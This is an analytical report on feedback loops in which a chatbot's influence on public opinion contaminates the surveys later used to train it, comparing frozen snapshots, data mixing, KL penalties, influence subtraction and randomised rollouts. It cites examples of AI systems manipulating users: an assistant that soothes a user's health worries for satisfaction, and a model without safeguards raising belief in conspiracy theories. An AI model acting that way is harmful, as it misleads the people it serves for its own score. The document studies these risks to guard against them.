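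| Those of every version he could become, none of which may do worse than with no system | Leave him alone | Often permits only doing nothing |

Each objective can either reward influence that people may reject or prevent the system from helping at all. The evidence comes from toy examples with chosen numbers, which show that an objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

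### From one person to a population

Carroll and colleagues suggest that their framework could also describe the changing preferences of a whole society. The choice between earlier and later opinion arises there too, as does lock-in.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. People's values move towards whatever suits current social conditions, but the assistant pulls them back towards its record of their past values. Let *c* be the fraction of the remaining distance that people adapt per step, *p* the strength of the assistant's pull, and *u* the speed at which the assistant updates its record. For one user and steadily changing conditions, the user's values end up behind by the distance that conditions travel in

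(*p* + *u*) / (*u* × *c*) steps

With the default settings of *p* = 0.1, *u* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.05, the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 if the assistant has no pull. When the record is frozen (*u* = 0), the formula gives no finite lag. The equations then imply that people's values move only a third as fast as conditions, so the lag grows at every step.

This is good evidence that anchoring has a downside, but it can't show whether the benefits outweigh it. In the model, some set of values suits society best, and people left to themselves learn it. The assistants have an out-of-date picture of their users but no slant of their own. An anchor therefore has no illegitimate influence to keep out, and a stronger one can only do harm.

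The comparison with Bob fails in other ways. Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later request she makes for unhealthy food. There is some reason to hold Alice to her earlier wish because she made the rule for herself. People who told a pollster in 2022 what they thought of school spending did not ask anyone to hold them to those views, and they had no right to bind other people to them.

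The members of a population also change. Everyone who has turned 18 since November 2022 is missing from an adult survey taken before then. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's argument that people form their core values early in life, so a society's values change as new generations replace old ones. Public opinion can then shift without anyone changing their mind, and the new adults have no earlier adult views to consult.

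Bob's scores before and after the change may not be on the same scale. In one of the examples, a person gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, and after the influence gives them 25 and 20. Both versions would rather be left alone, yet maximising the score at each moment favours influence, because the influenced version gives higher numbers to both options. A poll of a population avoids this problem by counting each respondent once.

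### Three ways to change a public's mind

The three cases that follow are invented. Suppose 60% of a public want to cut foreign aid, many because they believe it takes a quarter of the national budget, when it takes 1%. A chatbot gives people the correct figure, and support for a cut falls to 45%. If the developer freezes the reference distribution, the next version will still favour a cut in 60% of its answers, while stating that aid takes 1% of the budget. With an influence strength of 0.1, those answers would raise support for a cut to 46.5%.

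That seems wrong. The snapshot is accurate about unassisted opinion, since 60% would still want a cut without the chatbot, but the people who changed their minds have better reasons for the new view than they had for the old one. Even before they used the chatbot, most of them would have wanted to know the true figure, so an objective that requires every version of a person to agree might still allow the correction.

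Suppose a chatbot brings up the benefits of a congestion charge whenever anyone asks about traffic. It soon runs out of new arguments, but support rises from 40% to 50% over two years, and many of the new supporters can't say what convinced them. A frozen reference keeps the target at 40%, so the developer doesn't mistake people being worn down by repetition for public demand. This seems right, but it doesn't prevent the repetition, since the next version could match the 40% exactly and still mention the charge in every conversation about traffic.

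Repetition is not always objectionable, however. Kanwal and Tran point out that public health bodies try to change people's desires about smoking, and that many institutions treat such efforts as legitimate. If a chatbot had turned people against cigarettes through repetition, the polls might show the same ten-point change, and a frozen reference would exclude that too.

In the last case, 10% of the public initially supports a demand by deaf residents for sign-language interpreters at council meetings. A chatbot helps the residents write clear letters and articles, which convince other people, and support rises to 25%. With a frozen reference, the target stays at 10%, and the chatbot keeps giving the old majority's answer to people who have changed their minds. This seems wrong for the same reason that value-lock is a worry.

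Using the preferences people would have developed without the system also puts support at 10%, because the residents might never have got their argument across without the chatbot. But a wealthy lobby could use the same chatbot to produce thousands of letters for people who barely care about its cause. Counting the residents' success while excluding the lobby's requires a reason from outside the poll.

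### What each side can claim

The case for the snapshot is clearest when the company has something to gain. Suppose its chatbot moves 5% of the public to a view that suits the company, and the company's next survey includes those people. The company can then truthfully say that its model reflects public opinion, and the more people the model influences, the better its answers appear to match what the public wants. Carroll and colleagues describe the same thing happening to Alice in another version of her story. Her assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, and in the end she really is satisfied.

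A snapshot removes that advantage, and nobody has to prove that the company intended it. The argument requires only that the company had not yet influenced people in 2022, not that they were wiser then. Similarly, a judge who owns shares in a firm must leave its case to someone else, however fair the judge may be.

The case for using current opinion is that people are entitled to change their minds, and a company that keeps reporting their old answers misrepresents them. Elections count the vote of someone who believed a misleading advertisement the same as any other vote. Democracies restrict how campaigns behave, and a court may order a new vote after an unfair election, but it does not reinstate the previous election's result.

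Earlier opinion may also be less informed than later opinion. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change both what people know and what they value. Before such an experience, people are poorly placed to judge the views they will hold afterwards. Kanwal and Tran argue that people form preferences by dealing with tools, media and institutions, which is another reason not to treat earlier opinion as free of influence.

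### Whether data can separate good influence from bad

The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* combines both concerns in one requirement, that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. If developers could tell the two kinds of change apart, they could update the reference for corrections and good arguments and leave out the effects of manipulation, which would resolve most of the dispute. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can make that distinction from data.

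Carroll and colleagues give a reason for doubt with the example of Diana, who is tired, scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it nudges her anyway, she becomes energetic, is glad it did, and would want it to do so the next time she was tired. Her scores and the effects of the system's actions are identical to those in Bob's case, yet many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. No formula that uses only the preferences and how they change can give both answers.

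Real choices are just as ambiguous. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. When the same pair came up again, people changed their answer 6 to 20% of the time on average. Some participants considered fewer factors in later sessions. They may have been tired, in which case a developer should prefer their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone, even when they follow the same people over time, and need to know people's reasons. In a poll, random changes in opposite directions would largely cancel out, but a shared tendency to simplify would not, and most polls don't ask for reasons.

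The prospects are better for questions of fact. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had people talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. In the first of four experiments, with 1,092 participants, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. The two shifts did not differ significantly in size, so someone who saw only the average shifts could not have told which group the model had misled.

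The groups did differ on other measures. Belief moved by at least 40 points for 16% of those who heard the case against the theory, but for only 7% of those who heard the case in favour. The clearest difference appeared when a model went back over the conversation and corrected its false claims. People whom the model had misled then believed the theory 5.8 points less than they had at the start. In a later experiment with newer models, the effect of arguing against a theory persisted after the same kind of review.

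A developer could adapt this test by showing survey respondents what a chatbot had got wrong or left out and then asking the question again. If respondents kept their view, the developer would have more reason to include it in the reference distribution. This would probably work for the foreign aid figure, but it is harder to apply to the congestion charge because fact-checking can't show which arguments a fair conversation would have included.

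It would be easier to check whether opinion moved towards the model's answers or away from them, but that cannot show whether the model's influence was legitimate. A chatbot that misled people about the aid budget while presenting the snapshot's shares could move opinion away from those shares and so pass the test. Someone would still have to judge what the chatbot had told people, and if the company did the judging, it would regain the control over its reference that the snapshot was meant to take away.

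## Combining a snapshot with newer data

Freezing the reference completely and retraining on each new survey are the two extremes. A developer can also combine old and new data in four main ways: training on a mixture of surveys, penalising the model for moving away from the snapshot, estimating the model's influence and subtracting it, or surveying people whom the model has hardly reached. The opinion figures that follow are calculated from the simple model with invented inputs, except where a source is named.

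### Mixing old and new surveys

Let *w* be the *snapshot share*, the snapshot's weight in the training data, with the latest survey making up the rest. Each new model then presents

m(next) = w × snapshot + (1 − w) × x + b

With the earlier values (an influence strength *k* of 0.6, a training bias *b* of 4 points and unassisted opinion at 50) and *w* set to 0.5, the first model still moves observed opinion to 52.4. The second model trains on 51.2, the average of 50 and 52.4, and presents 55.2. The presented figure eventually settles at 55.7 and observed opinion at 53.4, compared with 60 and 56 under ordinary retraining.

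Half the data has more than half the influence on the result. The newer survey is only 40% current unassisted opinion, and the other 60% repeats what the previous model presented, which itself came partly from the snapshot. Solving for the value at which the model settles gives

m = [w × snapshot + (1 − w)(1 − k) × s + b] / [1 − (1 − w)k]

With these numbers, the snapshot gets 0.5/0.7, or 71%, of the weight, and current unassisted opinion gets the remaining 29%. The developer would have to reduce the snapshot share to 29% to give the two equal weight.

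| Snapshot share of the data | Snapshot's weight in the result | Presented opinion | Observed opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (retraining) | 0% | 60.0 | 56.0 |
| 25% | 45% | 57.3 | 54.4 |
| 50% | 71% | 55.7 | 53.4 |
| 75% | 88% | 54.7 | 52.8 |
| 100% (frozen) | 100% | 54.0 | 52.4 |

The extra weight also applies to the snapshot's errors. If the old survey was 10 points too high, a half-and-half mixture permanently keeps 7.1 of those points. If unassisted opinion drifts by 1 point per round, the mixture falls another 0.71 points behind each round, compared with 1 point for a frozen model.

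A mixture is a hedge, because its final error always lies between the errors of retraining and freezing. Suppose opinion has risen from 50 to 60 since the snapshot and then stopped. Retraining ends 10 points too high and freezing ends 6 points too low, while a mixture with a snapshot share of 0.4 is exactly right because the error from the snapshot's age cancels the training bias. If opinion has instead fallen to 45, retraining ends 10 points too high, freezing ends 9 points too high, and an equal mixture ends 9.3 points too high. A developer who knew enough to choose the perfect share could correct the errors directly.

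### How quickly a mixture forgets

Hardt gives exact results for a related case, in which a language model trains repeatedly on a mix of real text and text from its own latest version. The real text always comes from the same distribution. If a fixed fraction λ of each training set is machine-written, each round multiplies the model's distance from that distribution by λ, so λ^*t* of the original distance remains after *t* rounds. If half the text is real, about 6% remains after four rounds. If a tenth is real, it takes 22 rounds to reduce the distance to 10% of the original.

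The error vanishes even if the fraction of real data shrinks towards zero, provided that the fractions add up to infinity over time. The sequence ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on meets this condition, but ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on does not, and it leaves half the original error forever.

Developers often keep old data and add to it, which slows the process down. In an accumulating pool, machine-written text from early versions stays in the training set, and each new batch is a smaller part of the whole. Hardt shows that if every round adds the same amounts of real and machine-written text, the error shrinks in proportion to

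1 / *t*^f

where *f* is the real share of each addition. With *f* at one half, a tenfold reduction in error takes about a hundred times as many rounds. With *f* at one tenth, it takes ten billion times as many.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, add random sampling error to this picture. In their study, a model repeatedly estimates the average and spread of a bell-shaped distribution from a growing pool of real and machine-made samples, without knowing which are which. The estimates converge on the truth as long as a fixed share of each addition, however small, is real. If that share is more than half, the average squared error of the estimated mean falls in inverse proportion to the size of the pool, as fast as it would with only real data. Below half, the error falls much more slowly. To halve it, the pool must grow to 32 times its size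 if 90% of each addition is machine-made, and to about 10¹⁵ times its size if 99% is.

They also calculate how much labels would help. Without labels showing which samples are real, an estimate from a pool of a million samples, about 100,000 of them real, is roughly as accurate as one from 100 real samples alone. A snapshot's date serves as its label, so the developer always knows which answers came from before deployment and can choose how much weight to give them.

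Other researchers have looked for the best weight to give real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that with equal amounts of real and synthetic data, it is about 62% (the reciprocal of the golden ratio). *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) finds the same weight for one kind of regression and a weight of at least half for another. Neither figure carries over directly to public opinion, because both assume that the real data still describe what the model is trying to learn, whereas a snapshot describes the public of some years ago.

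The theorems also assume that new human data is free of the model's influence, which is in doubt here. Suppose a developer starts a pool with the snapshot and adds one new survey of equal size each round, with *k* at 0.6 and *b* at 4 as before. After ten additions, the model presents 57.5, which is still below the 60 reached with ordinary retraining. But the snapshot is by then only one of eleven surveys in the pool, and the figure keeps rising towards 60 as more are added.

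### A penalty for leaving the snapshot

Instead of changing the data, the developer can change what training rewards. The procedure fits the latest survey but adds a charge that grows as the model's answers move away from the snapshot. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence used to train on survey shares, the developer chooses the presented shares *m* that minimise

KL(latest survey ‖ m) + v × KL(snapshot ‖ m)

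where *v* is the strength of the penalty. Apart from terms that do not involve *m*, this equals

−Σ (survey share + v × snapshot share) × log m

and a sum of this form is smallest when *m* is proportional to the quantity in brackets. The shares must add up to 1, so

m = (latest survey + v × snapshot) / (1 + v)

With squared error, a penalty of *v* is again equivalent to a mixture in which the snapshot's share of the data is *v*/(1 + *v*). A penalty of 1 corresponds to a share of one half, which again gives the snapshot 71% of the weight at *k* = 0.6.

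This penalty leaves the endpoint at 50 if the snapshot is accurate and training adds no bias, whereas Hardt's regularisation pulls predictions towards zero.

The penalty can also reduce bias from the training procedure. Mixing affects only the data, so that bias comes in afterwards at full strength. Suppose instead that the 4 points of bias arise while the penalty is in force, perhaps because the same stage of training rewards answers that raters like. With *v* at 1, the penalty halves the bias each round, and the model settles at 52.9 instead of 55.7. The penalty would not reduce bias from a later stage, or from an instruction that the operator adds after training.

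Developers already use a similar penalty when they train a model on human ratings. They pick the probabilities π that maximise

average reward − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the *reference model*, normally the model as it was before this stage, and τ is the strength of the penalty. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) sets out the known solution, in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to

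π_ref(answer) × exp(reward / τ)

Suppose the reference model says "yes" half the time, and raters' preferences give "yes" one more unit of reward than "no". The new model then says "yes" 54% of the time when τ is 6 and 73% of the time when τ is 1. As τ approaches zero, that share approaches 100%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) also argues that maximising reward with no penalty leaves only the majority opinion. It proposes a different penalty that makes the model's answers match the proportions of raters' preferences. This would preserve minority views, but the loop would remain, because raters may already have picked up some of those preferences from an earlier model.

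The penalty used in fine-tuning is a poor substitute for one that keeps a model close to a snapshot. It keeps the model close to another model, whose picture of the public may be wrong, and it applies to every kind of text instead of only survey questions. It also puts the two distributions in the opposite order inside the divergence, which matters when a developer wants two anchors, such as an old one and a recent one. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* proves that the exact solution then combines the references by multiplication. If one reference gives a view 10% and the other gives it 50%, equal weights produce 25% before any reward is applied, whereas an ordinary average would be 30%. If either reference gives a view zero probability, the combined result does too.

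Fixed reference models also go out of date, and the usual remedy would be dangerous for a model's picture of public opinion. In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA (2025) trained a small model for a long time on mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The penalty for departing from the reference increasingly dominated training and the model stopped improving, so NVIDIA periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained. After one reset, the model recovered from a sharp decline in coding performance. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resets worked better than using a weaker penalty from the start or weakening it gradually.

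In mathematics and coding, automatic checks can show whether the model has improved before it becomes the new reference. No such check exists for public opinion, so the new anchor has to be a survey. With *v* at 1 and the 4-point bias added after the penalty, a developer who instead reset the reference to the previous model each round would end up presenting 70, which is worse than the 60 reached with no penalty.

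### Estimating the influence and subtracting it

Subtracting the model's influence from a new survey requires an estimate of *k*. Hardt shows how to get one from three consecutive models, using a method called *two-step decoding*. The method works because retraining shrinks an error by the same factor every round.

Suppose a model presents 60, and the next two versions, each fitted to the latest survey without any training bias, present 56 and 53.6. The first change is −4 and the second is −2.4. Their ratio gives the influence strength:

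k = −2.4 / −4 = 0.6

The second figure must be 40% unassisted opinion plus 60% of the first figure. Therefore

s = (56 − 0.6 × 60) / (1 − 0.6) = 20 / 0.4 = 50

The developer can stop there without waiting for retraining to converge. Waiting makes the method less useful, because once the model has converged, the changes are zero and their ratio is undefined.

If unassisted opinion instead rises from 50 to 51 between the two rounds, the third figure becomes 0.4 × 51 + 0.6 × 56, or 54, and the changes are −4 and −2. The method then gives a *k* of 0.5, which understates the model's influence, and an unassisted opinion of 52, which is higher than unassisted support ever was. Hardt notes that the ratio no longer isolates the model's effect if conditions vary over time, unless the developer can restrict how they vary.

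Sampling error distorts the results even more. Suppose the last survey has a standard error of 2 points. If its result is one standard error too high, at 55.6%, the method gives a *k* of 0.1 and unassisted support of 55.6%. If the result is one standard error too low, at 51.6%, the method gives a *k* of 1.1 and unassisted support of 100%. Two-step decoding therefore needs either very large surveys or a very large initial error.

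Repeated training bias causes another error in the method. With *s* at 50 and *b* at 4, three consecutive models present 54, 56.4 and 57.84. The ratio of the changes is correct, at 0.6, but the method estimates unassisted opinion at 60 instead of 50. The same three numbers would result if unassisted opinion were 60 and the developer had no training bias. The sequence of models reveals only the sum *s* + *b*/(1 − *k*), and further retraining cannot separate the two terms.

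The developer can also measure the training bias by comparing what the model presents with the survey it was fitted to. The difference here is 4 points (56.4 − 52.4), and correcting for it brings the calculation to 50. This works only for errors that arise in training. If the polling firm overstates support by 4 points every time, the model matches its survey perfectly and the method still returns 60. To correct that error, the developer would need independent evidence, such as a survey by another method or a referendum on the same question.

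Researchers who study recommender systems have faced the same problem for longer. In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) tried to recover people's true ratings of films, jokes and other items from ratings that a recommender may have influenced. They state that this is impossible without strong modelling assumptions, since any rating could equally well be sincere or a result of the recommender's influence. They assume that the recommender uses a particular formula, that people follow it with a constant probability, and that its effects are too weak to dominate. They also assume that each person's average rating is about the same as it would have been without the recommender. This last assumption may be acceptable for ranking films, but a developer measuring public opinion is trying to detect shifts in the average.

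Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, correct for a different distortion: a recommender gets the most data about the items it recommends. Their algorithm weights each rating according to how likely the system was to recommend the item, which improved recommendations in simulations. But their model assumes that the system affects which items people rate, not their underlying tastes, so the method can't remove the system's effect on people's opinions.

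Comparing people at one moment, as with two models deployed at once, avoids the problem of drift. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out when such a comparison can reveal a prediction's effect. If a system's prediction depends only on a person's characteristics, people with the same characteristics always receive the same prediction, and in general no analysis can separate the prediction's effect from that of the characteristics. If the system adds some randomness, these people receive different predictions and researchers can measure the effect. In tests based on census income data, using past predictions as an input improved forecasts when the system had added randomness and worsened them when it had not.

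A chatbot that draws its answers at random from the reference distribution would produce this randomness in normal use. The developer would log which answer each person received and survey those people later. A post-trained model that gives nearly everyone the same answer produces hardly any randomness. The theory also assumes that each person reacts only to their own prediction, which is doubtful for opinions that people discuss.

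### Asking people the model has not reached

The most direct replacement for an old snapshot would be a current survey of people with little or no exposure to chatbots. It would capture drift because these people live through the same events as everyone else. The developer also would not need to know *k*.

In the United States, 51% of adults never use a chatbot, according to Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026). These non-users are not representative of the public. The share is 77% among people aged 65 and over but 34% among those under 30. Among non-users, 83% gave lack of interest as a reason, 79% gave concern about personal information, and 76% gave distrust of the answers.

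Weighting by age would fix only part of this. A 25-year-old who avoids chatbots out of distrust may also differ from other 25-year-olds on regulation, business or science. Suppose no chatbot has influenced anyone, and a policy has the support of 55% of users and 45% of non-users, with equal numbers of each. Overall support is 50%, but a survey of non-users would put it at 45%.

A developer could instead compare how much each group has changed since the snapshot, which removes any constant difference between them. This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without chatbots. For example, concern about AI rose by 13 points among adults under 30 but fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64, who use chatbots less. A developer who used the older group as the comparison would attribute a 25-point rise in concern among the young to chatbots, even if the two groups would have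 diverged anyway.

Some people who don't use chatbots are still exposed to AI. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* that 60% of US adults read AI summaries in search results and 49% use chatbots. So at least 11% of adults, more than a fifth of non-users, read the summaries without using a chatbot.

Chatbots also influence non-users through friends and relatives who use them. Suppose chatbots move their users from 50% to 56% support, and conversations with those users move everyone else to 53%. A survey of non-users would then put unassisted support at 53%, and comparing the two groups would show a 3-point effect when the real effect on users is 6 points. A low-exposure group is therefore a worse guide to unassisted opinion on subjects that people discuss more with each other.

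The group of adults who don't use chatbots is also shrinking. Gottfried and colleagues report that 33% of adults used chatbots in 2024. The group may not disappear soon, because two-thirds of non-users told Pew they were unlikely to start within a year. If everyone who thought it at least somewhat likely did start, about 40% of adults would still be non-users. But those who stay away longest will probably be the most unusual, so selection bias gets worse as the group shrinks.

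A *randomised rollout* avoids the selection problem. The company gives a new version to most people at once and makes a randomly chosen group wait, so those who wait differ from the rest only in their exposure to that version. They can still use another company's chatbot, so the comparison measures the influence of one model but doesn't remove the influence of others. That may be enough for a developer who wants a reference independent of their own model.

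Assigning the new version by town, so that everyone in a town gets it at the same time, would reduce spillover between neighbours. But people could still read posts by users elsewhere, and splitting people by town, with only a few dozen towns, gives a much less precise estimate than assigning the same number of people one by one. Even with individual assignment, a simple survey needs about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference on an evenly split question. Gottfried and colleagues' survey had 5,119 respondents in all.

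Another limit is that holding back a version for two months lets a company measure only two months of influence, although the full effect may take years. With a longer delay the company could measure more, but it would lose revenue and keep a better product from the people who wait. For similar reasons, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues expect some organisations to avoid randomising predictions, and they note that regulation currently rules this out for loan interest rates.

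### What an operator would have to measure

The choice among the four methods depends on quantities that no AI company appears to have published.

| Quantity | How an operator could measure it | What it would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Presented opinion | Sample ordinary conversations on survey topics and record which views the replies support | Comparing it with the survey used in training gives the training bias, and repeating this after each stage shows whether a penalty would act on that bias |
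| Influence strength | Give random groups versions that present different shares, then survey both | How much weight a given snapshot share really has, and how much there is to subtract |
| Drift | Survey the same questions regularly among people who are waiting for a new version | How old a snapshot can be, and whether two-step decoding is safe |
| Survey error | Repeat the survey with another sample and another method | Whether changes between rounds are large enough to decode |
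| Spillover | Vary the share of people in each town who get the new version, and survey those who did not | Whether a low-exposure group can stand in for the unassisted public |

An operator that has only dated surveys can mix them or use a penalty, but it has to partly guess the weight. To subtract the model's influence, it needs to know at least what opinion the model presented and how strongly the model influences people, and it has to measure that strength again whenever a new version changes how persuasive the model is. Using a low-exposure group requires a measure of spillover, and the operator has to plan a randomised rollout before the release.

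Much of this evidence cannot be recovered later. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' positive results all require a record, made during data collection, of which prediction each person received. A company that does not log which model version answered each person, or does not keep old versions for testing, cannot estimate past influence, however many surveys it runs afterwards.
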